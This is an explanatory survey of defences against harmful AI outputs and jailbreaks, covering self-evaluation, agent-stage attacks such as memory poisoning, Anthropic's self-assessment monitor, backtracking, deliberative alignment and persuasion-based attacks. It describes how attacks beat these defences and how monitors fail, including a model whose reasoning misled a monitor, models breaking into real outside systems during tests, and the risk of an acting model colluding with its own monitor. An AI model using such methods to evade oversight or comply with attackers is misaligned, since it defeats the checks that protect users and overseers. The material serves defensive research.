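Results for individual attacks varied widely around the average. Self-evaluation cut the success rate of requests written in code or cipher from 40% to 0% in one family. It lowered the success rate of TAP, in which an attacking model refines fluent prompts, only from 40% to 38%. The reminder lowered TAP's rate to 6%. Each rate is based on 50 requests, so a difference of two percentage points is a single request.

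The reminder stopped far more attacks than self-evaluation but made Llama refuse 55 of the 250 harmless prompts (22%), compared with 20 (8%) without a defence. For most companies that would be too many. On Qwen, the reminder raised over-refusal only from 2.4% to 4.8%, so an operator has to measure over-refusal on its own model.

Self-evaluation appears to have reduced over-refusal on Llama from 20 prompts to 13. A check that can only withhold answers shouldn't be able to reduce refusals, so the difference probably comes from variation between runs or in the grading. The other small differences may also be unreliable for this reason. On Qwen, over-refusal rose, as expected, from 2.4% to 4.4%.

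Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and speed into an overall score, and self-evaluation came first for Llama. But that score measures security on plainly harmful requests, not on jailbreaks. The results on the nine attacks are more useful to a company worried about attackers, and there the reminder let through about a third as many jailbreaks as self-evaluation did.

The newer results for PARDEN are mixed. On Llama it stopped more jailbreaks than self-evaluation, which fits its designers' argument that refusing to repeat an answer comes more naturally to a model than judging it. However, it was about nine times slower than no defence and refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. On Qwen it refused half of the harmless prompts, and the share of XSTest's plainly harmful requests that received harmful answers rose from 3.67% to 44.33%. A filter that only removed answers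 could not cause this increase. One possible explanation is that when PARDEN detects a problem, it shows the user the model's second text, which for Qwen was often not a refusal.

Low attack success can also mean that a system refuses too much to be useful. Two of the 16 defences allowed no harmful answers to XSTest's requests on either model, but they also refused every harmless prompt.

### When the reply is clean but the agent isn't

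A chatbot usually produces only an answer, but an agent also takes actions before it replies. For example, someone might ask an agent to find a journalist's home address and daily routine. The agent draws up a plan, runs several searches and saves the results in its memory. A self-check then reads the final reply, classifies it as harmful and replaces it with a refusal. But the searches have already run, and the address is still in the agent's memory, where a later request may retrieve it.

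Mia and colleagues looked for this problem using AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents, and three attacks. AgenticRed automatically develops jailbreak prompts, MINJA plants harmful material in the agent's memory, and TRACE targets how an agent divides a task into steps. The table compares the final replies with what happened earlier.

| Attack | Harmful replies: no defence | Harmful replies: self-evaluation | Earlier stage measured | Unsafe: no defence | Unsafe: self-evaluation |
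|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 0% | Plans | 35% | 26% |
| MINJA | 17.3% | 0% | Memory | 93% | 96% |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 0% | Plans | 91% | 94% |

Judging self-evaluation by the replies alone is misleading, because it would appear to have solved the problem. Even the undefended agent would look fine by that measure. With TRACE, the attack raised that agent's share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, while its share of harmful replies fell slightly, from 13.5% to 11.5%.

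Self-evaluation did not make tool use safer. Under TRACE, 68% of interactions with task-related tools were unsafe without a defence, and 79% were unsafe with self-evaluation. These figures need some care because AgentHarm's tasks are themselves harmful. Even with no attack, 94% of the agent's search inputs counted as unsafe, perhaps because any harmful request passed to a search tool counts. The tests therefore show that a final check leaves earlier stages unprotected, but they do not measure how much damage an agent would do in the world.

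The perfect scores on final replies also come from a small sample. The percentages are all consistent with 52 tasks, and a defence that failed 5% of the time would have about a 7% chance of passing all 52.

Self-evaluation also raised the average time per task from 122 to 503 seconds under TRACE and from 33 to 104 seconds under MINJA, although it had added less than a second on simple prompts.

An operator can deal with the earlier stages by checking actions before they happen. Mia and colleagues describe two systems that do this. Progent compares every tool call with a list of permitted tools and arguments, and AgentSpec can interrupt an agent at fixed points and stop an unsafe action. These systems don't rely on the model to judge its own work, but someone has to write the right rules for them.

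### Rating every conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic described a self-check that it had been running on its models since June. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each reply, the system adds a short instruction and Claude responds with an assessment of the conversation. The assessment states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

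The user doesn't see this exchange, and the system leaves it out of the rest of the conversation. 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号* (2026), a Chinese news article on the research, describes one of Anthropic's examples. A user said that a script was for a company's security exercise, then asked for changes that turned it into ransomware. Claude made the changes, but its assessment classed the conversation as ransomware, recorded that Claude had not refused, and gave the conversation the highest priority, 10. In another example, Claude refused, and the assessment gave the conversation a priority of 5.

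The check takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation. A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Claude can continue from this cache, whereas a separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning. AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that the average assessment is about 10 tokens long and adds under 2% to computation. The original Constitutional Classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7%, and the later system of Cunningham and colleagues added roughly 1%.

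Anthropic had to teach Claude to write these assessments. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the company's detailed policies and produced model assessments for Claude to imitate. The training conversations included many in which Claude had gone along with a forbidden request, since those are the ones that a monitor most needs to catch. Ordinary training on such conversations would also teach the model to comply. Anthropic avoided this by counting errors only on the assessment:

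loss = −Σ *m* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token of the example, and *m* is 1 for tokens in the assessment and 0 for everything before it. The model is therefore given the harmful reply as input but isn't trained to produce it.

A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many assessments and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to AI寒武纪, the score covered the format, the decision to flag, the category and subcategory of harm, the record of whether Claude had refused, and how far Claude's priority rating was from the stronger model's.

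### What 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a general model that is told what to look for but not specially trained for the job. According to 新智元, the conversations were sampled from real traffic, and high priority meant a rating of 7 or more.

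These percentages measure agreement between two AI systems. If the stronger classifier overlooks some kind of misuse, self-assessment can overlook it too and still score 78%. Any misuse that self-assessment catches but the stronger classifier misses counts as a false positive. A sample carefully labelled by people would give a better estimate of the real detection rate.

The assessment flags harmful requests even when Claude refused them, so a flag doesn't mean that Claude gave a harmful answer. Claude may well find it easier to recognise a harmful request that it has just refused than one that it has just fulfilled, so we can't tell from a single detection rate for both how often it notices its own mistakes. Anthropic would need to report the rate separately for conversations in which Claude complied.

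The ability seems to grow with model size. According to 新智元, Anthropic compared four models at a 1% false-positive rate, and the smallest caught about 16% of violations, the next two 44% and 53%, and the largest 96%. Size may partly explain why self-evaluation did so poorly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, although Anthropic had also trained its models for the task. The results support the view in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that spotting misuse is a general capability that stronger models have to a greater degree.

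Self-assessment also works on subjects that its training left out. Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and then tested the model on the missing subject. AI寒武纪 reports that detection hardly fell, staying at 80% to over 90% for fraud. In everyday use, about a third of the flags concerned behaviour that Anthropic's existing rules didn't cover. A classifier with a fixed list of categories would have had trouble with these cases.

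### Why Anthropic doesn't use it to block

When a model flags its own answer as harmful, the flag informs later review and doesn't stop the reply. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and refers organisations with many serious flags to a team of people. This makes false alarms less of a problem, because even though a 1% rate produces many of them on a busy service, an organisation with a single mistaken flag is unlikely to be referred.

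Anthropic tested the system as a barrier on 24 attack tasks. 新智元 reports that attackers succeeded in 19 tasks (79%) without blocking and 13 (54%) with it. An attacker who is blocked learns which message caused the problem and can reword it and try again. When the system gave attackers no sign of detection, it flagged 21 of the 24 runs.

These runs come closest to testing self-assessment on conversations in which a jailbreak had worked. If the 21 flags and the 19 successes come from the same set of runs, self-assessment flagged at least 16 of the 19 successful attacks. That would be far better than Llama's self-evaluation, though 24 tasks is a small sample. The model may also have flagged some runs because of the attacker's earlier requests rather than its own harmful answer.

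The drawback of staying silent is that the user keeps the answer. In the ransomware example, the user left with a working script and Anthropic learned of it afterwards. This is tolerable for a campaign that takes weeks, but not for a single answer that could do great damage, so Anthropic describes self-assessment as an addition to its other defences.

It has found serious abuse in this role. According to AI寒武纪, it uncovered more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse by a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to automate romance and investment scams.

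Many users disliked learning that Claude was reporting on their conversations, and 新智元 notes that the only way to opt out is a business agreement under which Anthropic retains no data. For legitimate security testers, an administrator can instead add a note to the assessment instruction stating which systems they may attack, and Claude then flags only attacks on other targets. The note gives Claude some of the information about authorisation that it can't get from the text of a request.

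### How independent is the judge?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier may understand less than Claude, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded Claude to cooperate. Self-assessment relies on a new instruction at the end of the conversation to break the attacker's framing. The ransomware example suggests that this can work, and Anthropic trained Claude on such cases, but an attacker could also write a prompt with the later assessment in mind.

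There is direct evidence that persuasive text can mislead a monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of actions when it read this reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. The persuasive text in this case came from the model, but a judge that is misled by a model's text may also be misled by a user's.

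An operator could therefore hide the persuasive material from the judge, as PARDEN does by showing it only the answer. However, some answers look harmful only when read with the prompt, which is why Cunningham and colleagues gave their classifier both the prompt and the answer. Running one check with the prompt and one without it would cover both weaknesses, but it would take more computing and raise more false alarms.

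A different model used as the judge doesn't share the first model's weights, but it may still miss the same things. Claude learned self-assessment from Mythos Preview, and AI寒武纪 notes that Claude can't detect what Mythos Preview couldn't. The two Claude models may also have learned from much of the same material.

The problem is harder if the model itself is the source of the danger. Self-assessment has caught Claude taking actions its user had not authorised, so it can detect at least some of its own misconduct. But a model that deceived people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this risk of collusion between the acting model and the reporting model, which share weights and cache. We can't tell from the cases self-assessment has caught how many it missed, and only a judge with different weights could provide a second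 opinion.

Against human misuse, however, the judge needs to differ from the other defences as well as from the model that answered. More than half of the offending organisations identified through self-assessment had not triggered any of Anthropic's other safeguards in the previous month. Claude evidently doesn't share all its weaknesses with the classifiers, though it may have the same weaknesses when judging an answer as when writing it.

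## Can a model correct a harmful answer once it has begun?

Self-assessment flagged the ransomware script only after the user had it. Self-correction changes a harmful answer instead of flagging it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a fake letter from a landlord threatening eviction, to frighten a flatmate into moving out. The model should decline, but it starts to comply.

In critique and revision, the model finishes the letter and is then prompted to identify what is wrong with it. The critique might note that the letter impersonates the landlord and makes a false threat. The model then writes a new version, perhaps an honest note asking the flatmate to talk about moving out. The user sees only the note, but has to wait while the model writes three texts instead of one. If the service streams the draft, the user can read the harmful letter before the model revises it.

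In backtracking, the model gets as far as "You have ten days to leave", detects the problem, discards the text and starts again. The wait is shorter because the model never finishes the letter. A service that streams text must either delay some of it or delete an opening the user may already have read.

A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, can correct itself before the reply begins. It might start planning a threatening letter in someone else's name, recall a rule against impersonation, and decide to write an honest note instead. Unless the service displays the reasoning, the user sees only a pause and then the note, so strictly speaking the model has avoided a harmful answer rather than corrected one.

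### Why a second look often fails

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on help that no real user would have. The test program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide without it whether to change its answer, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's from 62.0% to 36.5%.

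The reason is easy to see in a formula:

accuracy after revision = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Here *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *s* is the share of right answers that revision spoils, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it fixes. A model that gets 95% of its first answers right and fixes half its mistakes gains 2.5 percentage points, but it loses that gain if it also spoils about 2.6% of its right answers. Similarly, when a chatbot's first answers are nearly always harmless, even a slight tendency to make good answers worse can do more damage than the useful revisions repair.

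Huang and colleagues also found that gains attributed to revision sometimes came from better instructions. In one writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. Putting the full instructions in the first prompt gave a score of 81.8 without revision, and revising those answers lowered it to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that models can usually improve an answer when they have reliable feedback on what is wrong with it, but struggle to produce that feedback themselves. Revision works well when an outside tool supplies the feedback, for example by running code. It can also work after training on many examples of feedback, often more than 100,000, or when the answer splits into parts that are easy to check, such as a list of politicians born in New York.

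The review casts doubt on studies in which models remove harmful content from their own text. In many of these studies, the first prompt didn't tell the model to avoid harm, so a better first prompt might have worked as well as the revision.

Newer work suggests that models often miss errors because the errors are their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

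blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples are polished answers that rarely show a writer making and fixing a mistake, whereas a typical reasoning example in two of the collections uses words such as "wait" and "but" dozens of times. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about level with the reasoning model built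 from it.

These figures come from errors that Tsui planted. When models saw their own real mistakes presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, possibly because they didn't know enough to catch the rest. Refinement can still make output worse even when models are trained to do it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 system in which this could happen.

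### Why safety may be easier than arithmetic

A harmful answer is probably easier for a model to correct than a wrong sum. A model that forges a threatening letter from a landlord to help someone frighten a flatmate has probably learned that it shouldn't, and would answer that way if asked. It only has to apply a rule it already has, whereas a model that gets a sum wrong may not have learned how to get it right. The remedy is also simpler, because a model that spots a harmful letter can always refuse, while one that spots a wrong sum still has to find the right answer.

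In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that unsafe text is often obvious once written, while invented facts and faulty reasoning are harder to recognise. Phan, Li and Lei (2025) offer some support in *Think Twice, Generate Once*. They had models estimate whether their own partial answers were harmful, and the estimates sharply separated harmful text from ordinary tasks. Even a version of Llama without extensive safety training did reasonably well.

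However, the argument covers only clear violations. A model asked for a sample eviction notice may have no rule to apply, because landlords and tenants have good reasons to want one. Tsui's planted errors were all harmless slips in maths and logic, so the size of the blind spot for harmful text remains unknown.

### Rewriting a finished draft

Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, tested critique and revision on 619 fixed jailbreak prompts. They used a separate model to score each of the chatbot's draft answers and had the chatbot revise only those scored as harmful. In the next prompt, they told the chatbot that its draft contained harmful content and asked it to explain the problem, then write a new answer.

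One round of self-correction reduced the attack success rate per reply from 74.1% to 2.0% on Starling, a small open model with little safety training, and from 79.7% to 5.3% on Zephyr, a similar model. Self-reminders reduced the rates to 48.8% and 64.4%. Further rounds of self-correction helped, but the improvement levelled off after about the fourth.

This is less impressive as self-correction than it looks, because the chatbot relied on the scoring model to detect that its draft was harmful. By the standards of Kamoi and colleagues, this is outside feedback, and revision already works under that condition. The scoring model also graded the final answers, so any harmful text it missed in the draft counted as a success for the defence.

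The effect on quality was mixed. On an automatic measure of helpfulness, Starling's revised answers scored 4.18, compared with 4.47 for the safe answers it gave without a defence. Zephyr's revised answers scored 5.44, compared with 5.01. All of these were replies to jailbreak prompts, so they don't show what happens to a harmless request when the scoring model raises a false alarm.

Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, used revision against a milder harm. They gave five small open models a fixed jailbreak prompt instructing them to write partisan summaries of the transcripts of 100 videos of US congressional debates. Each model then acted as an auditor, listing the biased language in its draft, and rewrote the summary using the audit, the draft and the original transcript.

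A larger model scored political neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased). Averaged over the five models, the drafts scored 2.47 and the rewrites 4.49, slightly above the 4.24 for summaries written from a neutral prompt. The rewrites were also about as accurate, complete and coherent as the neutral summaries. The paper's headline result is a rise from 2.14 to 4.56. The 4.56 comes from a version with extra instructions in the first prompt, and the 2.14 doesn't match the average of the baseline scores in the paper's table, 1.72.

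The version with extra instructions helps to answer the complaint about weak first prompts. Telling the model to set out both sides of the debate and stay neutral raised the average score of the first draft from 2.47 to 3.47, and revision then raised it by another point. A better first prompt therefore accounted for only part of the improvement against this attack.

The method is called "recursive self-correction" but used only one audit and one rewrite, so the study can't show whether more rounds would help. The task also suited self-correction unusually well, because the model could check its summary against a transcript, whereas a request for the landlord's letter comes with nothing to check the answer against.

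### Backing up partway through

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so once it begins a harmful answer, it tends to continue. Backtracking offers a way to correct this. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) explains that ordinary safety training tends to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply, so it does little to help a model that has already begun to comply with a harmful request.

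Zhang and colleagues trained models to abandon an unsafe answer partway through and start again. Each training example contained the beginning of an unsafe answer, a special reset token and a safe answer. The model learned to produce the reset token and the safe answer, but training didn't reward it for producing the unsafe beginning. When the trained model produces a reset token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it.

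After being trained to imitate these examples, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful requests. In another stage, the researchers used pairs of answers to train it to prefer a reset after an unsafe opening and no reset after a safe one. Llama then reset on about half of harmful requests.

On 1,033 harmful requests without a jailbreak, Llama gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time with backtracking, compared with 5.2% when trained on the same data without it. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, backtracking lowered the rate from 10.8% to 6.1%. On a general conversation test scored out of 10, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful word on the harmful requests. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

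The researchers then tried four attacks, with these success rates per prompt.

| Attack | Llama: ordinary training | Llama: backtracking | Gemma: ordinary training | Gemma: backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| Machine-tuned suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| Suffix also tuned to prevent a reset | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |
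| AutoDAN (fluent, machine-written prompts) | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

The suffix tuned to prevent a reset is a true adaptive attack. It did little better than an ordinary suffix on Llama and slightly worse on Gemma, even though the attacker had full access to the model and up to an hour of computing per prompt. To succeed, the attacker has to suppress the reset at every token, which is hard.

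AutoDAN was more effective, although it was not designed to defeat backtracking. It produces long prompts that resemble jailbreaks written by people, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these prompts were too unlike the training examples. Good results against odd suffixes may therefore be weak evidence that backtracking will stop fluent attacks, a problem that perplexity filters also have.

The model could reset only once per reply, so the study doesn't test extra rounds of correction. When asked for ten answers to each harmful prompt, ordinary Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of them, while the backtracking version did so for 16%.

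Discarding the whole reply also wastes any good text before the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a model that labels the type of violation and then goes back a set distance to remove only the offending part. The training examples are built from a complete safe answer, so the developers know exactly where the model should return and how it should continue.

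Progressive self-reflection, which Phan and colleagues introduced in October 2025, needs no such training. After every 32 tokens, the software adds a question about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful and compares the probabilities the model gives to those two words. If "harmful" is more likely, the model goes back to the last point that passed the check and tries again. Otherwise, the software removes the question and the model continues.

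The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on how many checks the model made.

| Attack or set of requests | No checks | 1 check | 8 checks | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 77.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| AutoDAN | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Machine-tuned suffixes | 73.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| PAIR (prompts refined by a model) | 28.6% | 26.5% | 22.4% | 18.4% |
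| Requests disguised as language games | 88.6% | 85.2% | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Requests disguised in code | 96.4% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 60.5% |

Extra rounds helped in every row. A single check stopped most of the plainly harmful answers, and later checks added little. The first check did almost nothing against disguised requests, and more than 45% of those attacks succeeded even when checks continued to the end. Phan and colleagues explain that the method can catch only what the model recognises as harmful. The result for PAIR is less certain because its percentages are consistent with a test of only 49 prompts, in which the checks would have reduced successful attacks from 14 to 9.

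The checks hardly changed accuracy in mathematics and general knowledge, but they took time. To reduce that time, the researchers trained a small program to predict how many checks each request needs. On Llama, this version let through 8% of attacks in one test and took about 4,000 seconds to summarise a set of harmless dialogues. A single fixed check let through 10% and took 4,822 seconds.

The published attacks in these tests all predate the defence. An attacker who knows about the checks would have an obvious target in the probabilities of the two words that determine the decision. The evidence for backtracking is stronger in this respect because its designers tried to defeat their own method.

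### Reasoning before the reply

Deliberative alignment is meant to correct a harmful answer before the user sees any of it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. To create training examples, the developers have a model reason about a request with the policy in its prompt. They then remove the policy, so the model being trained has to recall the rules. Given the request for the landlord's letter, a model trained this way might identify the rule on impersonation, consider whether it applies and draft a safer reply.

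The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, o1 was notably better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both rejecting harmful requests and allowing acceptable ones. The gain in safety therefore didn't come simply from refusing more. However, the models differ in many ways besides deliberative alignment, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

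Open models can learn the same habit. *STAR-1* (2025) uses a separate policy for each of eight categories of harm. It matches these policies to about 41,000 requests, then builds a training set of only about 1,000 examples from them. Some unsafe behaviour remains in models trained this way, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces it to the base model.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes models more resistant to attacks. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. In tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring any instructions in a marked passage, attack success usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

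Longer reasoning also helped against fixed jailbreaks. The researchers combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreak techniques and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

In the test with an adaptive attacker, a language model had up to 25 attempts to get an answer on a forbidden topic and could learn from each failure. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defending model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, as someone might ask for a sample eviction notice instead of a fake one. The answer might then no longer break OpenAI's policy, but the automatic grader still counted it as a success because the information was relevant to the original request.

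Tests with people gave a clearer result. Forty testers tried to get forbidden material out of o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Roughly doubling the number of attempts needed is useful, but it won't stop a persistent attacker.

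*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models, allowing between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When a model stopped reasoning too early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. Longer reasoning helped the models ignore instructions hidden in documents. QwQ-32B, for example, resisted about 35% of these attacks with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. But longer reasoning made little difference when the request was plainly harmful. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of such requests at every length.

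The difference fits the idea that models need a clear rule. In the tests with hidden instructions, the prompt explicitly told the model not to follow them, whereas the harmful requests came without a written policy and many were ambiguous. Some models may also have too little safety training for extra reasoning to build on. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that additional reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust.

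A model's reasoning can contain harmful text, and each extra token is another chance for that to happen, just as longer prompts gave Google DeepMind's probes more chances to raise a false alarm. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. A service that displays its model's reasoning therefore has to check that text as well, because it may contain harmful material even when the final answer is a polite refusal.

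### When the attacker's words stay in view

A model that revises a harmful answer may be misled again by the prompt that led to it. A self-check that reads the whole conversation has the same weakness.

Kim and colleagues examined the cases where self-correction failed and found that most failures occurred during the rewrite, after the model had produced a critique. In the example they give, the critique correctly explained why the draft was dangerous, but the model then wrote another harmful answer because it was still following the attacker's instructions about how to begin.

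The backtracking results show a similar sign. Under AutoDAN, Llama reset in 84.5% of cases, yet the attack succeeded in 37.0%. At most 15.5% of cases could have succeeded without a reset, so in at least 21.5% the model detected a bad start, began again and still gave a harmful answer. These cases make up more than half of AutoDAN's successes.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an operator could return a standard refusal whenever the model resets, instead of letting it try again. On Llama, this would cap AutoDAN's success rate at 15.5%. It would do much less for Gemma, which reset in only 23.5% of cases. The operator would also lose any helpful second answer, such as the honest note to the flatmate.

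Another solution is to stop the attacker's words from working as instructions. Kim and colleagues put the original prompt and the draft in JSON, a data format, so that the model would treat them as material to edit. After one round, this lowered attack success from 5.3% to 1.8% on Zephyr and from 2.0% to 0.5% on Starling. A similar separation may have helped in the bias study, because the inputs listed for the rewrite include the transcript and the audit but not the attacker's prompt.

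Tsui's experiments suggest another reason to use a fresh context. Models corrected far more errors when the text appeared to come from someone else, so showing a draft to a new copy of the model as a user's text might help it see the problem. The gain may not be as large for harmful drafts as it was for sums, and it could be much smaller for reasoning models, which have little or no blind spot to begin with.

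An explicit policy can also counter the attacker's framing, as the tests of longer reasoning show, but only if it covers the case. Neither a policy nor a fresh context can supply missing facts. Suppose the user says the flatmate is an actor who has agreed to receive the letter as a prop. Putting that claim in quotation marks keeps the model from treating it as an instruction, but the model still has to assess whether it is true. Removing the claim would keep a lie from influencing the answer, but it would also make the model refuse a playwright who was telling the truth.

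## How often do these defences stop persuasion?

A locksmith asks a chatbot how to bypass a car's immobiliser, the device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. He explains that a customer has lost both her keys. A car thief can send the same message. The wording is ordinary, and the reason is good if true.

A check that reads only the text has to treat identical messages alike, whoever sends them. If 500 locksmiths and five thieves send the same message, the check stops all 505 or none, so its detection rate on that message equals its false-positive rate. Better training can't separate the two groups without information from outside the message.

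Other kinds of persuasion, such as compliments or claims that other chatbots have already agreed, should be easier to resist because, unlike the locksmith's trade, they have no bearing on whether the model should help. Developers could in principle teach a model to ignore them without making it refuse honest users more often.

### How far persuasion moves a model

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, measured how much such pressure matters. It tested seven principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had described in people. For each principle, the researchers wrote two prompts of similar length and tone, only one of which used the principle. In the authority test, for example, both prompts mentioned a man who had promised that the model would help, but he was a famous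 AI developer in one and knew nothing about AI in the other. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, received each prompt 1,000 times, and the study included 28,000 conversations in all.

The two requests were mild. One asked the model to call the user a jerk, and the other asked for help synthesising lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that Meincke and colleagues describe as a regulated drug. Across both requests, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports that compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

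These differences may understate the effect of wording, because many of the comparison prompts contained more than a bare request. A bare request for the insult worked 19% of the time. In the test of social proof, the comparison prompt said that only 8% of other models had agreed, yet it worked 90% of the time. It also said that the request was for a study and that the user didn't mind, which may explain most of its success.

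*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, though none is the strongest in its family. Every request was now for help making one of six regulated substances, including an anabolic steroid, an opioid and a barbiturate. There were 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in total.

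Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It had some effect in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the effect was statistically significant in 19. The table gives the compliance rates with and without each principle.

| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Regulated substances, three newer models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
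| Liking | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the total rise in 2026. It gets the model to grant a milder request first, so a check that reads only the latest message would miss it. The ranking of the other principles is less informative, because Meincke and colleagues found that a principle's effect depended heavily on how they worded it. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, reports that one appeal to a personal tie raised Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request from 6% to 66%.

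The average effect was 16 percentage points, down from 39 in 2025. Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the insult, which was an easier request. That can't be the main reason, because persuasion had also raised compliance on lidocaine by 38 points. The newer models' training or reasoning is a more likely cause. Their written reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, for example with "The user is trying to butter me up." However, all three models had reasoning switched on throughout, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

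The researchers also chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This left room for persuasion to make a difference, but 35.3% is therefore not a typical compliance rate for dangerous requests. The results are weak evidence about requests involving nerve agents or biological weapons, which developers train their models to refuse much more firmly. Neither study added any defences, so the figures show how well the models' own refusals withstand persuasion.

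### The first tests of defences

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had earlier listed 40 persuasion techniques in 13 groups, drawn from decades of social science. They include respectable techniques, such as presenting evidence, as well as threats and misrepresentation. In a first experiment on GPT-3.5, the most effective technique depended on the subject of the request, so a filter that recognised only a few techniques would not have been enough.

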